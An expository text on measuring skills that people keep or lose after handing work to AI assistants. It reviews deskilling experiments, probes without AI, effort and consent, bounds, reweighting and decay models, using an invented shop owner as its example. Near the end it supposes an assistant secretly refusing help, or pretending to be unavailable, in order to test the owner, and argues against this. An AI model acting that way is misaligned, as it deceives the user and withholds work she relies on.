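In late 2021, four centres in Poland began using an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The system was on some days and off others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors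 had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

The centres assigned examinations to AI or no AI at random by date, but only after the system arrived. The 6-point drop comes from comparing the periods before and after its arrival, so anything else that changed between them could have caused it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a paper on how to test whether people learn from AI help, makes the same criticism.

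The later group of patients was slightly younger and included more men, but adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop. The centres had no record of why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination, so Budzyń and colleagues could not adjust for those patients' reasons.

Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

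A lower rate tends to follow an unusually high one even if nothing has changed, an effect called regression to the mean. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7 per cent, had the largest drop, 12.1 points.

Another result in the study makes it harder to blame lost skill alone. In the later period, the detection rate with AI switched on was 25.3 per cent. This was lower than the doctors' rate before they had AI, though not significantly so after adjustment, even though randomised trials have found that AI raises detection by about 8 points on average. One would expect this if the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that doctors in trials do worse than usual when the AI is off, which makes its benefit look larger than it is.

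Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They did 47 per cent of their examinations without AI in the later period, so they were still practising. The researchers suggest that the doctors had become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when the AI was off. If so, they were making less effort, and could still find adenomas by looking more carefully. The study had no data on how long the doctors spent looking while withdrawing the camera, which might have helped to distinguish lost skill from reduced effort. It also did not measure whether detection recovered after a period without AI.

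### Giving up after AI help

Randomised experiments avoid having to compare different periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 1,222 participants in total. In each, one group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and a control group worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. Each session lasted about 13 to 15 minutes.

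| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group / control | Skipped: AI group / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% |
| 2: fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3: reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

All these differences were statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment.

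The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass this check by copying answers. The rule removed 25 per cent of the control group and only 3 per cent of the AI group, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. The second experiment screened people with an unassisted pretest instead, which removed similar shares of both groups. The gap in solve rates was 6 points, down from 16 in the first experiment.

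Extra skipping accounts for about half of the gap in both fraction experiments (9 of the 16 points in one and 3 of the 6 in the other), and extra wrong answers account for the rest. Participants knew that wrong answers carried no penalty, and their pay did not depend on their score. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping as a sign of low persistence, independent of ability. That may be slightly too strong, since people are also more likely to skip a problem they can't do.

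The wrong answers are harder to interpret. People in the AI group may have been careless, or the control group may have improved by solving problems alone and seeing the correct solutions, in which case part of the gap is skill that the AI group never gained. Lower persistence and missed practice are both more plausible than lost skill, because a few minutes with an assistant are unlikely to make adults forget how to do fraction problems they had just solved in the pretest.

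How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who asked for hints and 89 per cent for those who did not use the AI. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but people chose how to use the AI, so they may have differed in motivation from the start.

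Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop in persistence. After seeing an AI finish problems in seconds, people may feel that working alone takes too long. They may also miss the chance to find out what they can do for themselves. Either could affect the shop owner without reducing her skill at the accounts. However, Liu and colleagues gave the final problems right after removing the AI and they report no later test, so the effect might last for months or wear off within an hour.

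### Skills that people never learned

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who knew Python but had no skill to lose with Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once, because they had never used it. All had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a random half had an AI assistant that could write the code for them. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

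The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme the researchers did the work through. The effect size was 0.74. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people working without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them.

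All 26 people with AI completed both tasks, but four of the 26 without AI ran out of time on the second. An estimator who looked only at the finished programs would have credited the AI group with more skill, even though it had learned less on average.

Using AI did not always prevent learning. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants and sorted those with AI into six patterns of use:

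| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

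The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so these scores don't show that asking questions causes learning. But they do show why an estimator needs to know how someone used an assistant. The finished work would be almost the same whether she had the AI write code and then asked about it or only pasted it in.

Some of these programmers never had much skill at Trio, so if they failed at it a year later, it would be wrong to say their skill had faded from full strength. They could learn Trio, but they would need about as long as a beginner, and an estimator shouldn't assume they would learn it as quickly as a former expert.

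### Later experiments

Studies published from May to October 2026 mostly find that work done with AI is a poor indicator of what people can do alone. They disagree about whether using AI leaves people worse off than if they had never had it.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a school trial that provides the clearest evidence of harm. In this trial of about 1,000 students, Bastani and colleagues gave some of them unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. These students did 48 per cent better during practice than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse when both groups took an exam without it. A version that guided students instead of giving them answers prevented most of the harm.

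*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a weaker effect. People solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help in some groups, then alone again. Between the two solo phases, average scores rose by 1.95 in the group without AI and by 1.32 in the group for whom AI help was cheap, though the statistical evidence for this difference was weak. Since both groups improved on average, the result suggests slower learning rather than lost skill.

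Other researchers found no harm from using AI. In a randomised experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI did no worse once it was gone, and those with less education did modestly better. The researchers do not call this gain learning, because the follow-up came immediately after the main task and did not require the same skills. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students who got earlier access to AI scored higher on their homework in mathematical proofs but were not clearly better or worse at solving new problems alone.

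Better performance with AI can even be associated with worse performance alone. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.31 between assisted and unassisted scores in a game, among 97 participants. Those who often explained their thinking to the AI later did better alone than players who never had AI. The assisted players also rated their success in the unassisted rounds higher than the other players rated theirs, though they did not reliably perform better.

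Most of these experiments last minutes or hours, but *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes one that followed people for several weeks. They were more accurate with AI, but their accuracy at the start of each session, before they used it, did not detectably improve. Their accuracy on new items straight after using AI declined over the weeks. Because accuracy at the start of sessions stayed level, this decline suggests a temporary effect of using AI, and it would be a mistake to record it as permanent loss.

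### A starting credit for each kind of skill

An estimator with no evidence of a recent attempt at the skill needs a starting figure, which later evidence can correct. The table gives the most these studies can support. The figures for pilots are success rates for single tasks and come from professionals who still flew hundreds of hours a year.

| Kind of skill | Starting credit | Main reason for caution |
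|---|---|---|
| Physical skill learned thoroughly and still used now and then | Close to the old success rate; the pilots managed 85 to 98 per cent | The pilots never stopped flying |
| Mental step that automation normally does | Well below the old rate for some steps; the pilots managed 56 to 100 per cent | The chance of completing every step can be far lower |
| Skill from a short course, unused for more than a year | The old score minus about 1.4 standard deviations | Turning this into a chance of success requires knowing how hard the task is |
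| Expert judgement that the person uses both with and without AI | Between the old rate and about a fifth less | The fifth comes from the colonoscopy study and may not reflect lost skill |
| Familiar task, attempted just after using AI | The old rate if the person tries, with a separate and lower chance that they will try | Nobody knows how long the drop in persistence lasts |
| Task completed only with AI | No credit based on the finished work; start from what a beginner can do | Some people learn a lot while using AI |

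The shop owner's skill at keeping accounts doesn't match any single row. It is mental work that has to be accurate, which suggests it fades faster, but it is also a real task she practised for years, which suggests it fades more slowly. The research supports rating this skill above her website skill if she practised it much more, but it doesn't establish the values of 0.8 for accounts and 0.2 for the website.

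It also doesn't give a yearly rate of loss. The earlier calculation used an invented rate, with a fifth of people losing the skill each year, and the real rate may not be constant. No study described here tested people who had handed an office job to an AI assistant for three years and then had to do it themselves, or measured how much practice they would need to recover the skill.

Until someone has that evidence, a reasonable range for the owner's probability of success at the accounts might be 0.4 to 0.95. If ζ = 2 and the letters are the only other task counted, the owner's individual power would be between 0.21 and 0.93 bits. Formulas for dating old results can narrow the range only if they use a rate of loss from a similar skill. Having the owner try the accounts for an afternoon might narrow it more.

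## Testing for skills a person is not using

A probe is a situation set up to test whether a person can do something they are not currently doing. For example, the shop owner could spend an afternoon doing an old month's accounts without her assistant. The estimator would then have a recent attempt to count and would rely less on guesses about how fast bookkeeping skills fade. Psychologists and therapists have used probes for decades, and their methods carry over fairly well to office work.

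### The gap that a probe measures

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put rats in a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day, and another found none until day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on their data, shows that by day 12 the second group did as well as the first. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had learned the layout without a reward and didn't use that knowledge until they had a reason to. Someone who judged the second group by its first ten days would have underestimated it. But the rats had walked the maze every day, whereas the shop owner hasn't done her accounts for three years.

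Stroke patients are a closer comparison. After a stroke weakens one arm, many people keep relying on the other, even once the weaker arm has recovered enough to be useful. Therapists use the term nonuse for the difference between what the weaker arm can do and what the patient does with it. They call it learned nonuse when the patient picked up the habit through experience, such as repeated failures soon after the stroke. *Use It and Improve It or Lose It* suggests three causes: the weaker arm has got worse, the other arm has got better, or the patient has lost confidence, perhaps after spilling hot coffee on someone. An improving assistant is like the arm that got better, because it can lead the owner to do her accounts less often even if her skill hasn't changed.

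*A Metric for Characterizing the Arm Nonuse Workspace in Post-stroke Individuals* (Dennler, Cain and colleagues, 2023) measures nonuse with a robot that holds a button at different points in front of a stroke patient. In the first phase, patients press the button with whichever hand can reach it most quickly and accurately. In the second, they may use only the weaker hand. The nonuse score compares the two phases, which take about 20 minutes each. Among patients who took both this test and an established clinical test, the two scores had a correlation of 0.69.

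An estimator could run the same two phases with the shop owner. The owner would work through a pile of jobs with the assistant available, then a similar pile with it switched off. The first phase would show how much she delegates, and the second what she can do alone. The second phase is enough to estimate her latent capability, but comparing the two would show how misleading her ordinary records are.

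Those records can be misleading. Flury, Massé and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical value of assessing motor performance in postacute stroke patients*, tested 15 patients in a clinic and then recorded their movements at home for about five hours. Four patients had the top score on a test of arm function. While sitting, one of the four moved the impaired arm for 1,346 seconds per hour and another for only 326. But the second patient moved the impaired arm 24 per cent longer than the good one, so that patient was using both arms little rather than avoiding the weaker one. Similarly, an estimator should compare how often the owner does her accounts with how often they need doing.

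A person's ability can also improve without changing what they do in daily life. *Improvement in the Capacity for Activity Versus Improvement in Performance of Activity* (2023) followed 156 people with stroke or Parkinson's disease through ordinary outpatient care. On clinical tests, 79 per cent improved, but three quarters of those people showed no corresponding improvement in their daily activity. Monitoring only their daily behaviour would have missed most of the recovery.

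### Fixing the conditions and removing the assistant

The World Health Organization's disability classification, the ICF, has separate ratings for what people do and what they can do. *Description of the person-environment interaction* reports on a large Italian study that used three of the ICF's ratings. Performance describes what a person does in their current environment. Performance without assistance is the level they would probably reach without other people's support. Capacity is the level they would probably reach if nothing in their surroundings helped or hindered them.

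For the owner's accounts, the three figures might be 0.99 in her office with the assistant on, 0.8 in her office with it off, and 0.85 in a quiet room with standard software. To judge how the owner would cope without the assistant, an estimator should use 0.8, because she would still be working in her office, with its interruptions.

Performance can be lower or higher than capacity. In the stroke studies, patients often did less than they could. But in *Prevalence and features of ICF-disability in Spain*, an analysis of a 2008 national survey, performance was much better than capacity in mobility, self-care and domestic life, presumably because people had help or equipment. Both patterns apply to the owner, who does less of the work than she could but ends up with better accounts than she could produce alone.

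Researchers often fail to report these conditions. *Exploring clinician-reported assessments of capacity and performance qualifiers in the ICF* reviewed five studies and found that four did not state whether the ratings measured capacity or performance, or whether patients had used aids or had help from someone. Readers can't compare scores without this information. Before testing the owner, the estimator should write down which software she may use, whether she may search the web, how long she has and how much notice she gets.

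A questionnaire can specify conditions too. *What Affects the Quality of Score Transformations?* quotes a survey that asks people to rate certain difficulties "without taking into account any help". The owner could answer similar questions about all her delegated jobs in a few minutes. Her answers would depend on how well she knows her own abilities, so they would be more useful for choosing what to test than for replacing the tests.

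Closing the assistant may not remove all the help, since her accounting software may also suggest categories for each expense or correct entries automatically. The estimator has to decide whether those features are ordinary tools or part of the help under study. The test should also not come right after a session with the assistant, because people in the experiments that withdrew AI gave up more easily just after using it.

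A test without the assistant also leaves out what the owner does well with it. The owner's skill at correcting the assistant's drafts, for example, needs its own test. A rehabilitation method called constraint-induced movement therapy has the same problem. Patients wear a mitt on the better hand, which forces them to use the other. Ballester, Winstein and Schweighofer (2022), in *Virtuous and Vicious Cycles of Arm Use and Function Post-stroke*, point out that the mitt prevents two-handed tasks, which make up most of what people do with their arms and hands. They also describe data from 30 patients in which those with more severe impairments used the weaker arm more in two-handed tasks than on its own.

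### Choosing skills and tasks

It makes sense to first test the skill whose uncertainty most affects the result. Suppose the range for the accounts is 0.4 to 0.95, as before, and the range for the website is 0.05 to 0.4. With ζ = 2, the accounts contribute between 0.16 and 0.90 to the sum inside her individual power, and the website contributes between almost nothing and 0.16. The range of the accounts' contribution is more than four times as wide, so an estimator with time for only one test should test the accounts skill.

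The tester must then choose which accounts to give her. A test task is informative if people who have the skill and people who have lost it would get different results. The expected information from a task is the mutual information between her skill and the result.

Suppose the estimator thinks her bookkeeping skill is equally likely to be intact or mostly gone, and has three old sets of accounts to choose from. The chances in the table are invented.

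| Set of accounts | Chance of success if skill is intact | Chance if skill is mostly gone | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet month with ten receipts | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.02 bits |
| Ordinary month | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.21 bits |
| Year-end with foreign invoices | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.09 bits |

The quiet month is a nearly useless test because almost anyone would succeed. The year-end accounts are better, but we would learn little from a failure because even skilled people usually fail. The ordinary month is the best test because success would raise the probability that her skill is intact from 0.50 to 0.69, and failure would lower it to 0.14.

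If skill is a matter of degree, the best task is usually one that the person has about an even chance of completing, so the right difficulty changes as results come in. *Who knows what?* (Mercier, Morin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model of skill, difficulty and luck as the earlier arithmetic study. Suppose the best guess of a person's skill is 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and luck also has a standard deviation of 10. The first task should have a difficulty of about 50. If she succeeds, the best guess rises to 56, and if she fails, it falls to 44. Either way, the standard deviation of the guess falls to about 8.3. The next task's difficulty should match the new guess.

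The same study found that people can choose informative trivia questions to test someone's knowledge, and that their choices are consistent with this kind of calculation. A fellow shopkeeper might therefore be able to pick sensible test tasks for the owner without using a computer.

However, when difficulty is matched to the person, the raw success rate does not measure skill, because a strong bookkeeper given hard tasks and a weak one given easy tasks would both succeed about half the time. The estimator needs a model that accounts for difficulty to turn their results into a chance of success on ordinary work. To use the success rate directly, the estimator should choose tasks at random from the work the owner would face. For the accounts, that means drawing months from the whole year, including the busy ones around Christmas, when she is less reliable.

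### Getting a real attempt

A person who isn't trying will score badly whatever their skill. Personnel researchers distinguish typical performance, which is how people work from day to day, from maximum performance, which is how they work when they make a full effort. In 1988, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli proposed three conditions for maximum performance: people know that someone is evaluating them, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the task is short enough for them to stay focused.

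In *Working Hard and Working Smart*, Klehe and Anderson tested this idea with 138 people who spent an hour and a half looking up computer equipment prices. After about 45 minutes, the experimenter came in and watched for five minutes.

| | Before | While watched | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Correlation between output and a knowledge test | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

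Participants got more done while someone was watching, and their output was more closely related to what they knew. Even then, they spent almost a fifth of the time on other things, so "maximum" is an exaggeration.

*The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance* (Beus and Whitman, 2012) combined earlier research and estimated a correlation of 0.42 between typical and maximum performance. It also found that ability was more strongly related to maximum performance than to typical performance. *Person—Situation Predictors of Maximum and Typical Performance* (2007) studied 96 programmers and 181 cash vault employees, and found that general mental ability was related only to maximum performance. Ranking people by their daily output would therefore often put them in the wrong order for ability.

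A test understates a person's skill if the reward is too small. In the earlier customs form example, the owner's chance of a correct form without an assistant is 1 − k/(αμ), which falls as the reward μ gets smaller. Her chance was 0.90 when a correct form was worth £100 to her. If the estimator pays her £20 for a correct practice form, her chance is only 0.50, and she appears to have lost almost half of her skill.

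The estimator can check for low effort by offering the person a larger reward on some attempts, chosen at random. If her success rate is higher on those attempts, effort limited her score at the lower reward, so that score understates what she could do. The reward should depend on a correct result, because paying her for turning up gives her no reason to try harder.

People may also start out trying and then give up. *Disengage When Returns Diminish* (Much, Mutak and colleagues, 2026) models someone working on a problem as gathering information at a slowing rate. The person solves the problem if the information reaches a certain level, but quits if progress becomes too slow first. In one of the paper's illustrations, a test-taker quits after between five and six units of time, although eight would have been enough. The test scores this as a failure, just as it would for someone who could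 never solve the problem. By the paper's formula, the test-taker would have succeeded if they had been willing to keep working until progress slowed to about a third of the rate at which they quit.

An estimator testing whether a business owner can do her own accounts should record abandoned attempts separately from wrong answers, along with how far she got and how long she took. Telling her beforehand how long the job usually takes may help, so that she doesn't mistake slow progress for failure. If she quits anyway, that should count against her only if she would also quit when she needed the accounts done. She might well persist for longer with a tax deadline approaching than she would in a test.

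Watching people can make them try harder, but it can also make them nervous. Klehe and Anderson found that participants searched less efficiently while being watched than afterwards, though extra practice could explain the difference. To check whether nerves affect the owner's score, the estimator can leave her alone for some attempts and look only at the finished accounts. If she does better alone, the private score is the better guide to how she would manage in her own office.

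Someone who lacks confidence may not attempt the task. Ballester and colleagues describe an experiment in which stroke patients practised reaching in a virtual-reality system that secretly reduced their errors. The patients credited themselves with the improvement and became more likely to choose the weaker arm. Starting the owner on an easy set of accounts, and telling her that it is easy, might also give her some confidence without deceiving her. That first set should not count towards her score.

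### Turning attempts into an estimate

A beta distribution is a convenient way to combine a starting belief with test results. It uses two numbers, a and b, to describe a belief about a chance of success, and its mean is a/(a + b). Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b.

Suppose the estimator's belief about the owner's accounts is Beta(3, 2). The mean is 0.6, and there is a 90 per cent probability that her true chance is between 0.25 and 0.90. She then attempts five randomly chosen months without the assistant and gets four right. The belief becomes Beta(7, 3), with a mean of 0.7 and a 90 per cent range of 0.45 to 0.90. The test mainly makes low values much less plausible. It hardly moves the top of the range, because four successes out of five is about what we would expect if her chance were 0.8 or 0.9. If letters are the only other job counted, using the mean as her C raises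 her individual power from 0.44 bits to 0.58.

The new mean is halfway between the old mean of 0.6 and the test result of 0.8 because the starting belief carried the same weight as the test's five attempts. A starting belief of Beta(30, 20) also has a mean of 0.6, but the same test would raise that mean only to 0.62. A belief that strong needs substantial evidence, such as results from many people who gave up similar work for a similar time.

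The calculation assumes that her chance of success stays the same throughout the test. If she is rusty, the first attempt may serve as practice for the rest. The formula gives the same answer whether her one failure came first or last, although the order matters if she was rusty. If she failed in the first month and then succeeded four times, the first attempt alone would give Beta(3, 3), with a mean of 0.5, for a job she had to do without practice. The four successes would be evidence of what she can do once she has warmed up.

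Several precautions help. The estimator can spread the attempts over several weeks, hold back the results until the end and report the first attempt separately. Before the test, the owner can enter a few receipts to get used to the software, without doing any of the steps being tested. Dennler and colleagues' results suggest that getting used to the equipment matters. Their patients' scores correlated at 0.66 between the first and second sessions, but at 0.95 between the second and third. The first session may have partly measured how people reacted to an unfamiliar machine.

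Repeating the test also makes the result more reliable. Dennler and colleagues report a reliability of 0.91 for the average of three sessions, where 1 means perfect agreement. This implies a reliability of about 0.77 for a single session.

Just asking someone about a skill can lead them to use it more. Ballester and colleagues describe a study in which asking stroke patients about their arm use increased it by about 10 minutes over five days. If the owner starts doing some of her own accounts after the test, the estimate will soon be out of date, though she may welcome the change.

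### Separating retained from recoverable skill

A first round of attempts measures retained capability. To measure recoverable capability, the estimator gives the person a fixed amount of practice, then tests her again on new tasks of the same difficulty. The practice should be what she would realistically do if she needed the skill, such as spending an afternoon with her old notes.

Suppose her chance of repairing the website rises from 0.2 to 0.55 after that afternoon. The neighbour who has never repaired a website also starts at 0.2 but reaches only 0.25 after the same practice. The comparison suggests that the owner is recovering an old skill and not just learning quickly from good notes, which would be hard to tell from her results alone. It isn't conclusive, because she may be a faster learner than the neighbour.

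With few attempts, this result could easily be luck. If the owner makes five attempts before practising and five afterwards, a rise from 0.2 to 0.55 is only about 1.2 times the standard error of the difference. Recording how long each step takes can reveal smaller improvements than counting finished repairs. A tester could also let her practise until she succeeds at, say, four repairs out of five, and record the hours this takes. If she needs far fewer hours than the neighbour, her advantage is clear even if both made few attempts.

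### Tests inside normal work

Someone who supervises an AI system may rarely do the work themselves, and the skill that matters is noticing the system's mistakes. If a supervisor approves everything, the record of approvals doesn't show whether they checked carefully or not at all. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, suggests sending human overseers examples that they should flag and seeing whether they do. The post gives no data on how well this method works.

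In the shop, a consultant could put errors into copies of the assistant's monthly accounts before the owner reviews them. Some might be obvious, such as a missing week of sales, and others subtle, such as a personal purchase recorded as a business expense. The system would need to restore the correct figures before anyone used the accounts, so that an error the owner missed could not end up in a tax return.

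The estimator must also count how often she flags accounts that contain no errors, because an owner who flags everything would catch every planted error without any skill. If she flags eight out of ten accounts with errors and three out of ten without, the difference between the two rates is 0.5. The difference is about zero for an owner who flags everything or flags at random.

She may miss an error because she doesn't know enough to recognise it or because she didn't look. To find out which, the estimator can return the accounts she approved by mistake and tell her that each contains an error. Suppose she flags six of 20 planted errors during normal work, then finds 12 of the other 14 when told to look. She catches 30% of the errors in everyday work but can find 90% when she knows they are there. Practice at spotting errors would probably help her little, and she might benefit more from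 a smaller workload or a warning when the assistant is unsure.

Both figures are useful, but for different purposes. The 0.9 measures her skill at finding errors when someone has told her that one exists. The 0.3 is closer to the protection she provides in practice. Crediting an overseer with the 0.9 would be risky if nobody will tell them when to look.

A perfect score on a few planted cases is weaker evidence than it seems. If she catches all ten errors in a test, her true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, because someone with that miss rate would catch all ten about one time in twenty. Planting many more errors would give a more precise figure but might change her behaviour, since she would look harder if half of her accounts were wrong. It may be better to plant a few cases each month and combine the results over a year.

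A commenter on the post points out that planted cases tend to cover failures that are expected and easy to define. Overseers may also recognise a mistake but report it too slowly, or not at all because they worry about liability. The owner might see that the assistant has underpaid her tax and say nothing for fear of a penalty. To detect these problems, the test has to record how long she takes to respond and what she does next.

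### Burden and consent

Tests take time and can be unpleasant. In Klehe and Anderson's experiment, eight of 150 volunteers left early and gave up their reward because the task was too strenuous or too boring. People who leave a test may differ in ability or motivation from those who stay, so the estimator should record their results as missing, not as failures. The shop owner would need five afternoons to attempt the accounts five times. If that is too much, attempting one ordinary month's accounts would provide some information, and she could stop there if the result made little difference to any decision.

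Secret testing avoids some of the problems with effort and nerves but takes away the person's choice. Dennler and colleagues used a secret clinical test for comparison. *Autonomy support encourages use of more-affected arm post-stroke* explains that the tester films patients doing everyday things, such as writing or turning the pages of a photo album, without telling them that they are being tested. Once patients find out, the test can't validly be repeated with them.

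Testing under time pressure is a more open alternative. Kim, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Habitual Arm Use Post-stroke With a Bilateral Time-Constrained Reaching Task*, had 22 patients choose which arm to use under different time limits. People who must respond quickly have little time to plan which arm would make a better impression. Dennler and colleagues relied on the same principle, and their patients knew about the test from the start.

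The owner can also consent to planted cases by agreeing in advance that some of next year's accounts will contain deliberate errors, without knowing which ones. She may check more carefully as a result, which may raise her detection rate somewhat. She should also know who will see the results. If her assistant's developer could use a low score to sell her a more expensive plan, or a bank could use it to refuse her a loan, she would have good reasons to decline.

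An assistant should not secretly test a person's skills by refusing to help or pretending to be unavailable. If it stopped responding just before a tax deadline to see whether the owner could manage alone, she might have to pay a fine. Old accounts and practice copies of the website provide much of the same information without that risk.

Her refusal to take a test is usually weak evidence about her skill. People who have lost a skill may be more likely to refuse, but so may people who are busy or dislike being watched. Suppose 60 per cent of owners who had lost the skill would refuse, as would 40 per cent of those who still had it. If the estimator initially put the probability that she still has the skill at 0.6, a refusal would lower it to 0.5. The estimator would have to keep a wide range for the accounts and look for other evidence to narrow it.

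## Estimating unused skills without a test

Several methods can estimate the shop owner's unused skills from existing records when she refuses a test or when a test would put a real tax return at risk. Each replaces the missing attempts with an assumption, and the result often depends more on that assumption than on the data.

Some of these methods need at least a few unaided attempts, and her recent log has none for the accounts. The owner of a nearby café has the same assistant but still does some of his accounts himself. Over 100 weeks, he did them alone in 60 and got them right in 48 of those. The assistant did the other 40. (These figures, like the others for the two owners, are invented.)

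### Bounds that assume nothing about missing attempts

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to report only what incomplete data imply. The estimator fills in the missing results with the worst possible values, then with the best. If the café owner would have failed in all 40 delegated weeks, his success rate over the 100 weeks would be 0.48. If he would have succeeded in all of them, it would be 0.88. In general, for someone who attempts a share a of tasks and succeeds in a share s of those attempts,

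a × s ≤ success rate over all tasks ≤ a × s + (1 − a).

The width of the range is 1 − a, the share of tasks the person did not attempt. A longer log doesn't narrow it. If the café owner kept the same habits for 1,000 weeks, we would have a more precise estimate of his 80 per cent success rate on the tasks he attempts, but the range would still be 0.48 to 0.88.

The shop owner attempts none of her delegated jobs, so her chance of success at each could be anything from 0 to 1, and her individual power anything from 0 to 2 bits. Crediting only her recent record gives 0 bits and crediting her old record in full gives 2, so neither estimate reflects the full range.

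A mild assumption about why someone delegates can narrow the range. If the café owner hands over the weeks he finds hard, his chance of success in those weeks is at most 0.8, which lowers the upper limit from 0.88 to 0.80. But if he hands over easy weeks because they bore him, his chance in them is at least 0.8, and the range is 0.80 to 0.88. The two ranges share only the value 0.80, so the estimator needs evidence about his reasons before using either.

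Bounds can still be wrong if the log is wrong. If the assistant silently corrected ten of his 48 successes, and nobody knows whether he would have succeeded without the corrections, the range widens to 0.38–0.88. Bounds also apply only to the weeks in the log, and he may have improved or declined since.

### Reweighting the attempts that exist

In reinforcement learning, where AI systems learn from rewards, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one policy would work using data from another. The café owner's actual policy is to do his accounts alone in some weeks, and we want to know how he would do if he did them alone every week.

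| Kind of week | Weeks | Done alone | Correct | Success rate | Weight of each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 1.5 |
| Busy | 25 | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 2.5 |

Busy weeks are a quarter of all weeks but only a sixth of his attempts, so his overall success rate of 0.8 is too flattering. To correct it, we weight each attempt by

weight = probability of attempting under the new policy / probability under the actual policy.

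Under the new policy he always attempts the accounts, so the numerator is 1. He attempted them in two thirds of ordinary weeks and two fifths of busy ones, so the weights are 1.5 and 2.5. The corrected success rate is (45 × 1.5 + 3 × 2.5)/100 = 0.75.

This works only if there is overlap, meaning that the data contain some attempts of each kind whose success we want to estimate. If he had attempted only one busy week, that attempt would have a weight of 25, so the estimate would be 0.925 if he got it right and 0.675 if he got it wrong. A common measure of the information in weighted data is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. By this measure, his 60 original attempts are equivalent to about 57 equally weighted ones. With a single busy week, his 51 attempts would be equivalent to only about 14.

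If he had attempted no busy weeks, their weight would be 1/0, but a program might not report a problem. Some versions of the method divide by the sum of the weights and would give 0.90, as though busy weeks were as easy as ordinary ones. Others divide by the total number of weeks and would give 0.675, as though he would fail every busy week. It would be better to report 0.90 for ordinary weeks and say that the rate for busy weeks is unknown, which puts the overall rate between 0.675 and 0.925.

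An estimator can check overlap by counting attempts. It is harder to check whether the busy weeks when he did the accounts himself were like the busy weeks when he delegated them. If he did them himself only when his receipts were in order, 0.30 is too high for the other busy weeks. The estimator can correct for this only if the log records whether his receipts were in order.

Overlap is harder to get for long tasks because the weights for each choice multiply. Suppose the shop owner's website repair takes ten choices, and in the log she makes each right choice half the time. A single recorded success would then have a weight of 2^10, or 1,024, in an estimate of what would happen if she always made the right choice. But a goal-conditioned policy for the website describes actions she hasn't taken for three years, so her recent log contains no repairs to reweight.

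### Lowering an old score over time

The shop owner does have an old record, and a retention model estimates how much of that old skill she still has. The simplest version uses a half-life h, the time it takes for the chance of success to halve:

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h),

where C0 is the old chance of success and t is the time since the skill was last in use. With a half-life of 12 months, a skill rated 1 stands at about 0.71 after six months. The longer the skill has been out of use, the more the choice of half-life matters.

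| Half-life | Credit after 6 months | Credit after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 12 months | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| 2 years | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| 5 years | 0.93 | 0.66 |

The retention studies give no half-life for delegated office work. The made-up loss of a fifth a year that we used earlier implies a half-life of about 3.1 years. To match the owner's true chances after three years, we would need a half-life of 9.3 years for the accounts and 1.3 years for the website, so no single figure for "office skills" could be right for both.

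A half-life taken from a group can also hide differences between people. If the average chance of success falls to 0.5, everyone may have a 0.5 chance, or half the group may have kept the skill and half lost it. With letters as the only other job and ζ = 2, everyone in the first case has 0.32 bits of individual power. In the second case, half have 1 bit and half have none, so the average is 0.5 bits. An estimator who enters 0.5 for each person in the second case gets 0.32 bits for everyone, which is below the true average and wrong for every person.

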